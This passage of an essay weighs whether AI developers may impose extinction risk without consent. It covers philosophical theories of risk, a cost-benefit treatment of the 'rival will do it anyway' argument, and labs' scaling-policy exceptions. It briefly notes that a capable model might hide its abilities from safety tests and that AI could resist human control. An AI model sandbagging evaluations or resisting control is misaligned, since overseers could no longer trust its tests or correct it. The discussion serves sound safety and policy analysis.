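But forbidding everything that the victim hasn't agreed to beforehand would be too strict. Sometimes nobody can tell who the victim will be, or can find out only at enormous cost. It is also unclear how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. Nozick considers setting a limit on expected harm, but this doesn't fit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. He finds no satisfactory theory and instead lists the ways a society can treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if those responsible compensate anyone they actually harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they expose to the risk.

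Compensation works fairly well for aircraft. Nozick would let a noisier kind of air service continue only if passengers gained more than the airport's neighbours lost, and he thinks it fairest for the airlines, and ultimately their passengers, to pay those neighbours. Airlines could also pay the families of people killed on the ground, though that does little for the dead. Nozick suggests that people might sell the right to such a payout while they are alive, so that everyone at risk would receive some compensation. Vaccine injuries are easier to compensate, and several governments already do so.

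None of this helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company would have to compensate everyone in advance. If a life is worth $10 million, compensation for a 5% chance of death would be $500,000 per person, or $4,000 trillion altogether, which is more than thirty times the world's annual output. The company could raise that much only from the wealth the project might create, so people would be compensated for the risk with a share of its uncertain gains.

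Nozick also would not require the public to compensate the company when it stops the company from taking the risk. He thinks the public should compensate people with epilepsy for the disadvantage of being forbidden to drive, because driving is an ordinary part of life. In his view, it owes nothing to a man it prevents from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process.

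In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, an essay reprinted in a 1986 collection, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson complains that Nozick supplies no theory of rights. Her own approach, as McCarthy (1997) explains it in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts from the idea that rights are not absolute. Suppose you are on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own to save my life. I may take it, but I must compensate you afterwards. I may not take it just for pleasure, or if you need it to stay alive. Roughly, the good that comes from infringing a right must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds it.

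McCarthy applies this to risk by multiplying each possible harm by its probability. Thomson doubted that we have a right against risk, but McCarthy thinks we do, and that a small benefit is enough to override it when the risk is tiny. In one difficult example, a man goes for a drive every Sunday and imposes a one-in-a-million chance of death on Jones, who lives by the road. Most people would allow the drive. Many would not let the man play Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun, even if the risk and the man's pleasure were the same. McCarthy suggests the difference may lie in the man's intentions.

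Like the Sunday driver, AI developers don't intend a catastrophe, but the risk they impose is far larger. For someone with forty years to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens expected life by about 20 minutes, and a 5% chance shortens it by two years. McCarthy's account easily permits flying and vaccination. It would permit the 5% gamble only for an enormous benefit, and perhaps not even then, because it leaves open that some burdens are too great for any amount of good to justify.

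Steigleder reaches a similar division in another way. Some risks are so much a part of ordinary life that a general ban would take away too much freedom. Others threaten people's well-being so much that anyone who imposes them needs a sufficient reason. Driving seems to be the first kind of risk, and a 5% chance of killing everyone the second. Steigleder also holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for any number of others, which would rule out some reasons that simply weighing harms against benefits would allow.

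### A fair exchange of risks

Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits exceed its total expected harm. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) objects that this ignores who bears the risk. In one example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could go in and stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, and 10,000 neighbours would each face a one in a thousand chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if he doesn't, so by the standard method he should go in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in, because doing so would be unfair to him.

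Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. Allowing only risks that benefit the person exposed would be too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's car journey, which doesn't benefit you. But you and the stranger can both gain if each of you accepts the risk from the other's driving. People can also exchange different risks. For example, you may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while somebody far away lives beside a factory that makes something you do use.

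An exchange can help everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other lives in safety and comfort. His final proposal is therefore that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Air traffic can meet this condition even for people who never fly, if they benefit from the trade and medical supplies that aircraft carry. A vaccine can meet it if every child is better off for being vaccinated. The 5% gamble has more trouble meeting it. Drivers gain the right to impose on others the same risk that others impose on them, but the rest of humanity gets no matching right to risk the lives of AI developers, so the public would have to benefit in some other way. Under Hansson's rule, a company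 that wanted to go ahead would need to guarantee everyone, before launch, a fair share of the cures that was worth the risk to each of them.

### What each person could accept beforehand

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if we can justify it to every individual. It does not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one, so we should save one person's life before curing any number of headaches. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky act by how it turns out for each person or by each person's prospects beforehand. Johann Frick defended the second approach in 2015.

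*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) uses an example of Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines. Rüger scores death at 0, life with one paralysed leg at 8 and life in full health at 10.

| Vaccine | Effect | Worst outcome for any child | Worst prospect for any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | 8 | 8 |
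| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health, and otherwise fails | 0 | 9.99 |
| 3 | Saves 999,000 children completely but fails for 1,000 whom doctors can identify | 0 | 0 |

If we judge by outcomes, we should choose Vaccine 1, because somebody would almost certainly die with Vaccine 2. Frick chooses Vaccine 2, because a doctor who cared only about any one child would choose it for that child. Whatever happened, the doctor could tell each family that it was the best choice for their child at the time. Both approaches reject Vaccine 3 in favour of Vaccine 1, because nobody could tell the 1,000 children who were known to be doomed that Vaccine 3 was the best choice for them.

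Air travel shows why contractualists are tempted by Frick's approach. If planes are bound to kill someone on the ground eventually, that person's complaint is much stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train instead, so judging by outcomes seems to forbid flying. If we judge by prospects, flying is acceptable because the risk to each person on the ground is tiny. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma in which judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, but judging by prospects threatens to turn contractualism into the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace.

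Rüger thinks that Frick's approach does let small benefits add up against a large harm. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one in ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, which puts them at 9.5 on the scale. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots the one in ordinary glass (about 9.62) than if he shoots at the others (about 9.52), so on Frick's approach you should let that one person die. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should make this right.

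The objection matters for public dangers because the victims are usually unknown in advance. It also matters for the 5% gamble, which does surprisingly well on Frick's test. If success would give everyone 1,400 years, as Bostrom's main example assumes, people taking a 5% risk would still have 1,330 years in expectation, compared with about 40 if nothing changes. But like Bostrom's go/no-go rule, Frick's test gives the same result for this gamble as for a treatment that is certain to kill a random 5% of humanity, because under contractualism only individuals' complaints count, not the further loss of humanity ending.

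### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks us to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Hardly anyone would agree. For a passenger with forty years to live, the jump would shorten expected life by nearly five months, about 40,000 times the time it saves.

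Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI launched the same month. The passengers know the odds of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for AI. The AI endangers eight billion people rather than the four in the car, although it could also do far more good than saving five minutes. The driver, unlike Altman, asks for permission. Häggström argues that all these differences give Altman an even stronger obligation to hold back.

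The stakes seem less one-sided than that. If one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge, saving five minutes could well be worth a 1% risk to that passenger. Bostrom thinks most of humanity is in roughly that passenger's position. But crossing the bridge would still put the two relatives in the car at risk.

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with one chance in 10³⁰ of killing everyone, there would be no reason to object. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his own, but he puts the current risk well above 10% and thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model.

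According to Häggström, the companies' safety tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities. They also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. Häggström concludes that it is wrong for the companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

A limit such as Aaronson's also has to cover the whole series of releases. If each new model had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. The total risk would be lower if one safe release were good evidence that the next would be safe, but a company still can't treat 2% as a new allowance for each release.

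Doctors may not risk a competent patient's life without informed consent, and a patient who refuses can stop the treatment. Häggström accepts that giving everyone the same power over large engineering projects would in effect forbid them. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but no such election has taken place. He argues that democratic consent would be needed even if AI killed nobody, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market.

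In the later reply to Bostrom, Häggström recalls the 2025 paper as insisting on informed consent, although the paper had found that medical standard unsuitable for projects on this scale. The reply sets agreement from a solid majority of the world as the minimum. In both, Häggström wants collective permission, which some people will have voted against.

### Vetoes, imagined agreements and majorities

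Hansson describes what would happen if everyone could veto actions that put them at risk. You could stop me from driving through your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal. We would block each other until hardly anyone could do anything.

A veto also fails to protect the people who would have gained from the step it blocks. People don't consent to dying of cancer or old age either, and if one objector could stop a project that would cure both, that person would be deciding for everyone who died without it. Steigleder's theory includes duties to help people, so even a defender of rights can't dismiss those deaths.

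A duty to rescue some people doesn't give the rescuer unlimited permission to endanger others. McCarthy allows that it may be right to speed while taking a critically injured person to hospital. It would plainly be wrong if speeding gave every pedestrian on the route a 5% chance of being killed. Deaths from disease are a strong reason to look for cures, but they don't show that a company may gamble with the lives of people who want no part in it.

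Hansson doubts that hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair and well-informed conditions, can settle much about whether we may risk their lives without asking them. People who maximise expected value would accept gambles that more cautious people would refuse, and neither attitude is obviously irrational. A philosopher can produce agreement by assuming that everyone uses the same decision rule, but the agreement then comes entirely from that assumption. Hypothetical consent is especially unhelpful for extinction risks, because that is where reasonable decision rules differ most.

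A vote at least records what people actually want. Voting is also fairer for extinction risks than for many local risks, such as an incinerator that a town votes to build beside its poorest district, because anyone who votes for a 5% chance of human extinction accepts the same chance of their own death. Some voters may still have much more to gain than others.

A vote in the United States would include only about 4% of the people whom an American company might kill, even if every resident could vote. If the whole world voted, a two-thirds majority would still leave about 2.7 billion people who had not agreed. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, so somebody else would have to decide for them.

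### Emergencies and proxies

Medicine has ways of deciding for people who can't consent. Doctors can operate on an unconscious accident victim without permission if delay would be dangerous, the operation is for the victim's benefit, and they know of no earlier refusal. They presume, usually correctly, that the victim would agree.

Unlike an unconscious patient, the public can say whether it accepts the risk. Asking everyone would be expensive, and Nozick considers whether high costs of reaching agreement could justify acting first and compensating people later. He concludes that efficiency alone does not justify this. Nor is the cost prohibitive here. At $5 a person, a global vote would cost $40 billion, which is little to spend before exposing each of those people to a 5% chance of death.

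The emergency exception would be more plausible if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in a month. A government with a risky way to deflect it could reasonably act without a referendum, because there would be no time to hold one and almost everyone would die if it did nothing. Ageing also kills almost everyone, but it is slow enough that a government would have time to hold a vote.

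Proxies are a better model for young children and for people with severe dementia. A good proxy tries to choose as the patient would have chosen or, if nobody can know that, in the patient's best interests. Even well-meaning proxies make mistakes. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which the people who would have made decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time alive for better health. Patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

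If proxies can misjudge one person they know well, a company is unlikely to do better with eight billion strangers. It also has a financial interest in the answer, which would make us suspicious of any medical proxy. Buchak suggests that when we don't know other people's attitudes to risk, we should take the most cautious reasonable one. A conscientious proxy who followed this suggestion would probably refuse the 5% gamble, at least if waiting could make it safer. But given the mistakes in the hospital study, a proxy should also hesitate to assume that old people have had enough of life.

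### Who gains from haste

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, other things being equal. Some won't live long enough for it to become safer, and others have less to lose if it fails. Suppose a launch now has a 5% risk of killing everyone, a launch in ten years has a 1% risk, and success brings immediate cures and a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Four people could then expect to live the following numbers of years.

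| Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who will otherwise die within a year | 1,330 | less than 1 |
| An 80-year-old with a 40% chance of living ten more years | 1,330 | about 560 |
| A healthy 20-year-old | 1,330 | about 1,390 |
| A 30-year-old who has 40 years left and will never get the new medicine | 38 | 39.7 |

The 20-year-old gains about 60 years by waiting, while the dying patient loses more than 1,300. If contractualists compare only the strongest individual complaints, and measure them in expected years, they get the odd result that one dying patient can outweigh every healthy young person in the world. They could avoid this by holding that losing the life you have is worse than missing extra centuries, but they would then have to abandon the simple measure of expected years that makes the gamble look so attractive.

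Bostrom also argues for haste from prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. This view gives extra weight to the sick and the poor, who Bostrom thinks mostly gain from speed. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their age is not a reason to expect them to prefer waiting. The gap in remaining years is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

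It is less clear whether the old are worse off than the young, because they have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and there is one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Judged by total lifespan, people of about 80 in rich countries may be the worst off, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people ever will.

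The argument about the poor depends on whether they would get the benefits. Bostrom mentions that people in the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but leaves such questions out of the paper, though any actual decision has to consider them. The 30-year-old in the table bears the same risk as everyone else and gets nothing for it, so that person should prefer never launching to waiting, and waiting to launching now. Many poor people today lack medicines that have existed for decades, so they would have good reason to ask for a firm guarantee that they would benefit before anyone cited their interests as a reason to hurry.

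### What the public would accept

Häggström cites polls, reported in 2023 and 2025, as evidence that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. That preference matters for a vote on whether to go ahead, but we can't infer from it how much risk people would accept in return for a cure for ageing. Someone who wants a slower race might object to any risk of extinction, or might accept a 2% risk but believe the present risk is 20%.

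Häggström guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think you were crazy to ask. Häggström may be right, but offers no survey data. The wording could also change the answers a lot. People told only about a 5% chance of killing everyone may compare the project with a safe and familiar future, while people told only about a cure for ageing would not see the danger. A fair question would state the risk, the likely benefit, who would receive it, and what might happen if people waited.

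Even people's careful answers might differ from what would benefit them most. Bostrom points out that people may misunderstand their own interests, disagree about how dangerous AI is, or say what sounds respectable. They may also care about others. For example, an old woman might want a later launch for her grandchild's sake. Häggström replies that it is paternalistic to override people's stated wishes because an expert thinks they are confused, and that this paternalism is particularly bad if it may kill them.

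People may be wrong about the odds, which is a reason to inform them before asking them. A vote should still count a grandmother's concern for her grandchild, because that concern is not a mistake. The answers would probably vary widely, as they did among the patients with multiple system atrophy, who were deciding only for themselves.

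## The claim that a rival will do it anyway

A company that could never get the world's consent to a 5% chance of killing everyone can still argue that holding back would protect nobody. If a competitor is about to impose the same risk or a larger one, people will face it whether or not they agree, and the company may improve their chances of survival by finishing first.

Even if a rival is determined to proceed and its project would turn out worse than ours, this reply works only if our entry would improve the overall odds after allowing for the haste it causes. There must also be no safer option that would improve them as much.

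### A test for one actor

Suppose a rival working alone has a 90% chance of completing a dangerous project, and the completed project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. We are more careful than the rival, so we consider entering. But a race would make both sides hurry, and one of us would certainly finish. The risk would be 15% if we won and 25% if the rival did.

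If w is our chance of winning, the total risk after we enter is

0.15w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 − 0.10w.

The total risk is below 18% only if w, our chance of winning, is more than 70%. With an even chance, racing would raise it from 18% to 20%, even though we are the safer builder.

More generally, let q be the chance that the rival finishes if we stay out, and a the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let b be the risk if the rival wins a race against us, and s the smaller risk if we win. Entering lowers the total risk if

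w > (b − qa) / (b − s).

| Change to the example | Chance of winning we would have to exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The rival is certain to finish without us | 50% |
| The rival has only a 70% chance of finishing without us | entry cannot help |
| Nobody hurries, and the risk is 10% if we win and 20% if the rival does | 20% |
| We use our lead to make the project safer, which cuts our risk to 5% | 35% |
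| Our example makes the rival more careful, which cuts its risk to 18% | 0% |

Haste causes most of the harm here. Without it, a 20% chance of winning would be enough to justify entering. The rival's determination also matters a lot. If the rival has a 70% chance of finishing if we stay out, instead of 90%, entering makes things worse even if we are sure to win.

The claim that a rival will do it anyway can also mean that the rival will do it eventually. Suppose the rival would take ten years longer without us, and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The rival's risk would fall from 20% to about 12%, and the total risk to about 11%. We couldn't get the total risk that low by entering now.

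These calculations include only catastrophes, but many people who use the rival argument fear the rival's success more than a catastrophe. If its success would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe, and ours would do no harm, we would need a 42% chance of winning instead of 70%. If its success would be half as bad, we would need only 18%. The decision therefore depends partly on how bad foreign domination would be, which Kavka and McMahan disagreed about when discussing nuclear weapons. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation about us, so game theorists model both sides at once.

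### George and the keener chemist

An actor who passes this test may still have a reason to refuse. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has a young family and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

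Williams thought utilitarians had to tell George to take the job and would find the answer obvious. He objected that they make George as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself. He also objected that they treat George's opposition to these weapons as one more preference to add up, rather than as one of the commitments his life is built on.

This objection doesn't settle every case. Williams also described Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and he suspected that the utilitarian answer, that Jim should shoot, was correct. If George could prevent an epidemic by taking the job and working slowly, few people would admire him for refusing to be involved.

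George's case also supports the rival argument much better than most real cases do. The laboratory has one vacancy, so by taking it he keeps the keener man out. A new AI company adds a second team without keeping anybody out, and the first team may work faster because of it. An engineer who takes a safety job at an existing company is closer to George's position, at least if the company would otherwise have hired somebody less careful.

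Some critics of AI companies argue that a rival's plans don't justify a company's actions, just as two gangs' plans to kill a man don't permit anyone else to kill him first, even more gently. Defenders answer that a company trying to build safe AI isn't trying to kill anyone, and is more like a surgeon whose operation lowers the patient's overall risk. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and AI companies don't have the consent of the people they put at risk.

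### "It makes no difference"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His examples include a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons because someone equally good would otherwise take the job, and the British claim that France would sell arms to South Africa if Britain didn't.

Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he took the excuse seriously. If the outcome would be the same either way, that has some moral weight. But he thought people were too quick to assume that it would be. They overlook side effects, such as the encouragement their refusal might give to others. They also ignore harms too small to notice.

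Glover showed what is wrong with ignoring small harms by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Each can now say that no villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even though nobody could detect it.

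A crowded race can work the same way. Suppose twenty companies each add half a percentage point to the risk of human extinction by making the others hurry. Each company can say that the danger would be much the same if it dropped out. Together they have added ten percentage points, and each company's share is 40 million expected deaths.

### The saviour premium

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how the rival argument can lead even people who are terrified of a catastrophe to rush towards it. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes the whole prize, but an AI with the wrong goals would ruin both players.

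Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and D how bad a catastrophe would be. Let p be the chance that the AI is safe if we deploy it, and r the chance that it is safe if the rival does. Deploying first is better for us than letting the rival deploy by

pV − I + D(p − r).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the benefit of keeping a less careful rival from launching, and it grows with D. Suppose we think our AI has an 85% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 75% chance, and deploying costs 50. If we ignored the danger of catastrophe, we would want to deploy first once the prize was worth about 59. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 300, we would deploy for a prize of about 24. If it would be as bad as losing 500, we would deploy even with no prize, just to stop the rival.

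So the player who most fears a catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry. But this depends on how certain the rival is to go ahead. Tan treats its acceleration as given, because the model starts with the race already under way. If there is only a probability q that the rival deploys when we hold back, the saviour premium becomes

D[q(1 − r) − (1 − p)],

which in the example is D(0.25q − 0.15). This is positive only if q is more than 60%. Below that, the more we fear a catastrophe, the more reason we have to hold back. Two people who are equally frightened of AI may therefore come to opposite conclusions, one joining a laboratory and the other campaigning to close it, because they disagree about what the competition would do.

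### Everyone thinks they are the safest

The saviour premium also depends on a comparison that people are badly placed to make. Tan cites three heads of AI companies who have justified their part in the race by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals. Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic had to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman described AI led by the democratic United States as the only hedge against an authoritarian version, though his argument seems to be more about politics than technical safety. At most one company can be the safest, so if several race because each believes it is, most of them are mistaken.

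There is little direct evidence on how accurately AI companies compare their own safety with their competitors', but people are generally not impartial about themselves. In Ola Svenson's 1981 survey, 88% of the American participants thought they were safer drivers than the median of their group. A company also knows its own precautions but only some of its competitors', and its staff have careers and shares that depend on the result of the comparison.

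Even a moderate error can reverse the decision. In the first example, we believed that the risk in a race would be 15% if we won and 25% if the rival did. If it was really 20% in both cases, our entry would raise the total risk from 18% to 20%.

Honest mistakes also cause trouble, through what Bostrom and two colleagues described in 2016 as the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take a step alone, and each judges independently whether it is worth taking, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose five laboratories could launch a system that none of them should launch, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it should. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If a launch needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance would be below 1%. Real laboratories read the same research and hire from the same pool of people,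 so their mistakes would partly coincide, which would weaken the curse but also make a majority vote less protective.

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to a race for superintelligence, where even responsible governments would probably disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious could decide for everyone. The claim that a rival will do it anyway makes this worse, because a cautious laboratory that expects a reckless one to launch has a reason to launch first. A single optimistic laboratory can therefore draw several more pessimistic ones into the race.

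### Who makes the argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent version of this claim in his 2024 essays on the coming decade of AI, which reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his warning that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Altman and Amodei have both argued that democracies must develop powerful AI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue against limits on training AI with copyrighted material, so the same premise can support demands that have little to do with survival.

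Amodei (2026) now says, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. But he wants the industry to slow down, and proposes laws to make it do so. He says Anthropic's strategy is to make competitors safer by example, not to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

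This is a claim that entering a race can make the rival more careful, as in the last row of the table. If so, a company doesn't have to win to help. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on whether the added caution among its rivals outweighs the effect of the faster pace. Amodei believes that the company's record supports the strategy, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

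### What companies promise when a rival is ahead

Companies have written the rival argument into their safety policies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But the policy had an exception from its first version, in 2023, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

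In February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, who said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

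Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the industry-wide safeguards only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

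Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if its competitors had none. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It has not lowered the protections already in place.

Other companies have similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures would depend on whether others in the field adopted them. Outsiders can more easily check an exception that applies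 only after a rival has released a system than one based on a forecast of what the rival will do.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes much of the responsibility for Anthropic's change and argues that it will reduce risk, partly because some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. Williams and Freund mostly accept this reasoning. A company that had to pause when its models became too capable would have an incentive not to admit that they had reached that point. But they think dropping the pledge also does some harm, because a real pause would have been a convincing sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. Glover thought people overlooked side effects of this kind.

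Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that the company abandoned commitments people had relied on. In a companion post, Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are supposed to be what safety requires, so if Anthropic does less, it is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic would answer that one company can't make the industry safe by following the recommendations on its own. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a company in the lead should do less than it recommends.

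Deciding to stay in a race is also different from deciding to enter one. In the first example, entering with an even chance of winning raised the total risk from 18% to 20%. If we left later and the rival relaxed, the risk would return to 18%. But if the rival was by then certain to finish and kept hurrying, our leaving would raise the risk to 25%. A company that was wrong to enter may therefore be right to stay. This is a real defence of the clauses, but a company could use it at every later stage to excuse problems it caused at the previous stage.

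### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race for artificial general intelligence is bad even for the country most likely to win. For much of their paper they grant that such AI may arrive soon, and that whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else.

They think supporters of racing worry about too few kinds of catastrophe. Technical research might prevent an AI from resisting human control, but it would not by itself prevent a dictator from using an obedient AI, a frightened rival from starting a war before it lost, a chain of social breakdowns, or a gradual handover of power to machines. If each of these five dangers had an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. Eliminating the first would lower it only to about 15%. Most of the others need political solutions, and laws and treaties take more time than a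 race allows.

A race would also make technical research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little if competition keeps the company from stopping. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that slower development would slow safety research too, because researchers learn most from advanced systems and can use them as assistants. This argument has some merit, and Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late relies on a similar idea, but a company with a competitor close behind is the least able to pause.

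Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. A country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate the others, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could keep such a lead when foreign spies can steal the models and foreign armies can attack the data centres. The usual reply is that AI could soon improve itself so fast that even a short lead would become decisive. They answer that people would also be most likely to lose control of AI at that point. If a small lead isn't decisive, coming second is less terrible too, which further weakens the argument about rivals.

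Their most important objection is to the claim that the rival will race anyway. They point out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent were certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic.

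The evidence about governments doesn't apply to companies, several of which say openly that they are building artificial general intelligence. A laboratory therefore has much better grounds for claiming that its competitors will continue than a government has for claiming that China will. But the laboratory may still be wrong to think that its own participation helps.

Rendall and colleagues returned to the evidence about China in October 2026. They found no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States had constructed almost the whole story of such a race, and note that much of the lobbying came from technology companies. A hawk could reply that a secret programme would look the same from outside. That is a good reason to watch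 China closely and be ready to respond, but a weaker reason to start a race that might lead China to join.

Aschenbrenner argues that racing can make AI safer, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, while a country only just ahead could not. In the first example, cutting our own risk to 5% lowers the chance of winning we need from 70% to 35%. But we have to use the lead for safety. If there is only an even chance that we will, our average risk is 10% and we need a 47% chance of winning.

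Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, given how little concern the Trump administration had shown about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that China might go to war to prevent one. They are less sure about the war, because both countries have nuclear weapons and because officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. China is also not the only possible rival. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of these projects are likely to be serious contenders, but a lead over one competitor may provide less time than it seems to.

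A country that fears a careless rival can also make the rival less careless. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend doing the same with methods for controlling AI, since no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. In the first example, suppose we stayed out and shared research that cut the rival's risk from 20% to 15%. The total risk would fall from 18% to 13.5%, which is lower than if we entered the race and were certain to win.

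This would not help someone whose main fear is that the rival will succeed, and the rival might ignore the advice. Supporters of racing can also argue that discovering such methods requires access to the most advanced systems. If they are right, a careful country has a reason to stay close enough to the frontier to study it, but not necessarily to get there first.

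## What kind of game a dangerous race is

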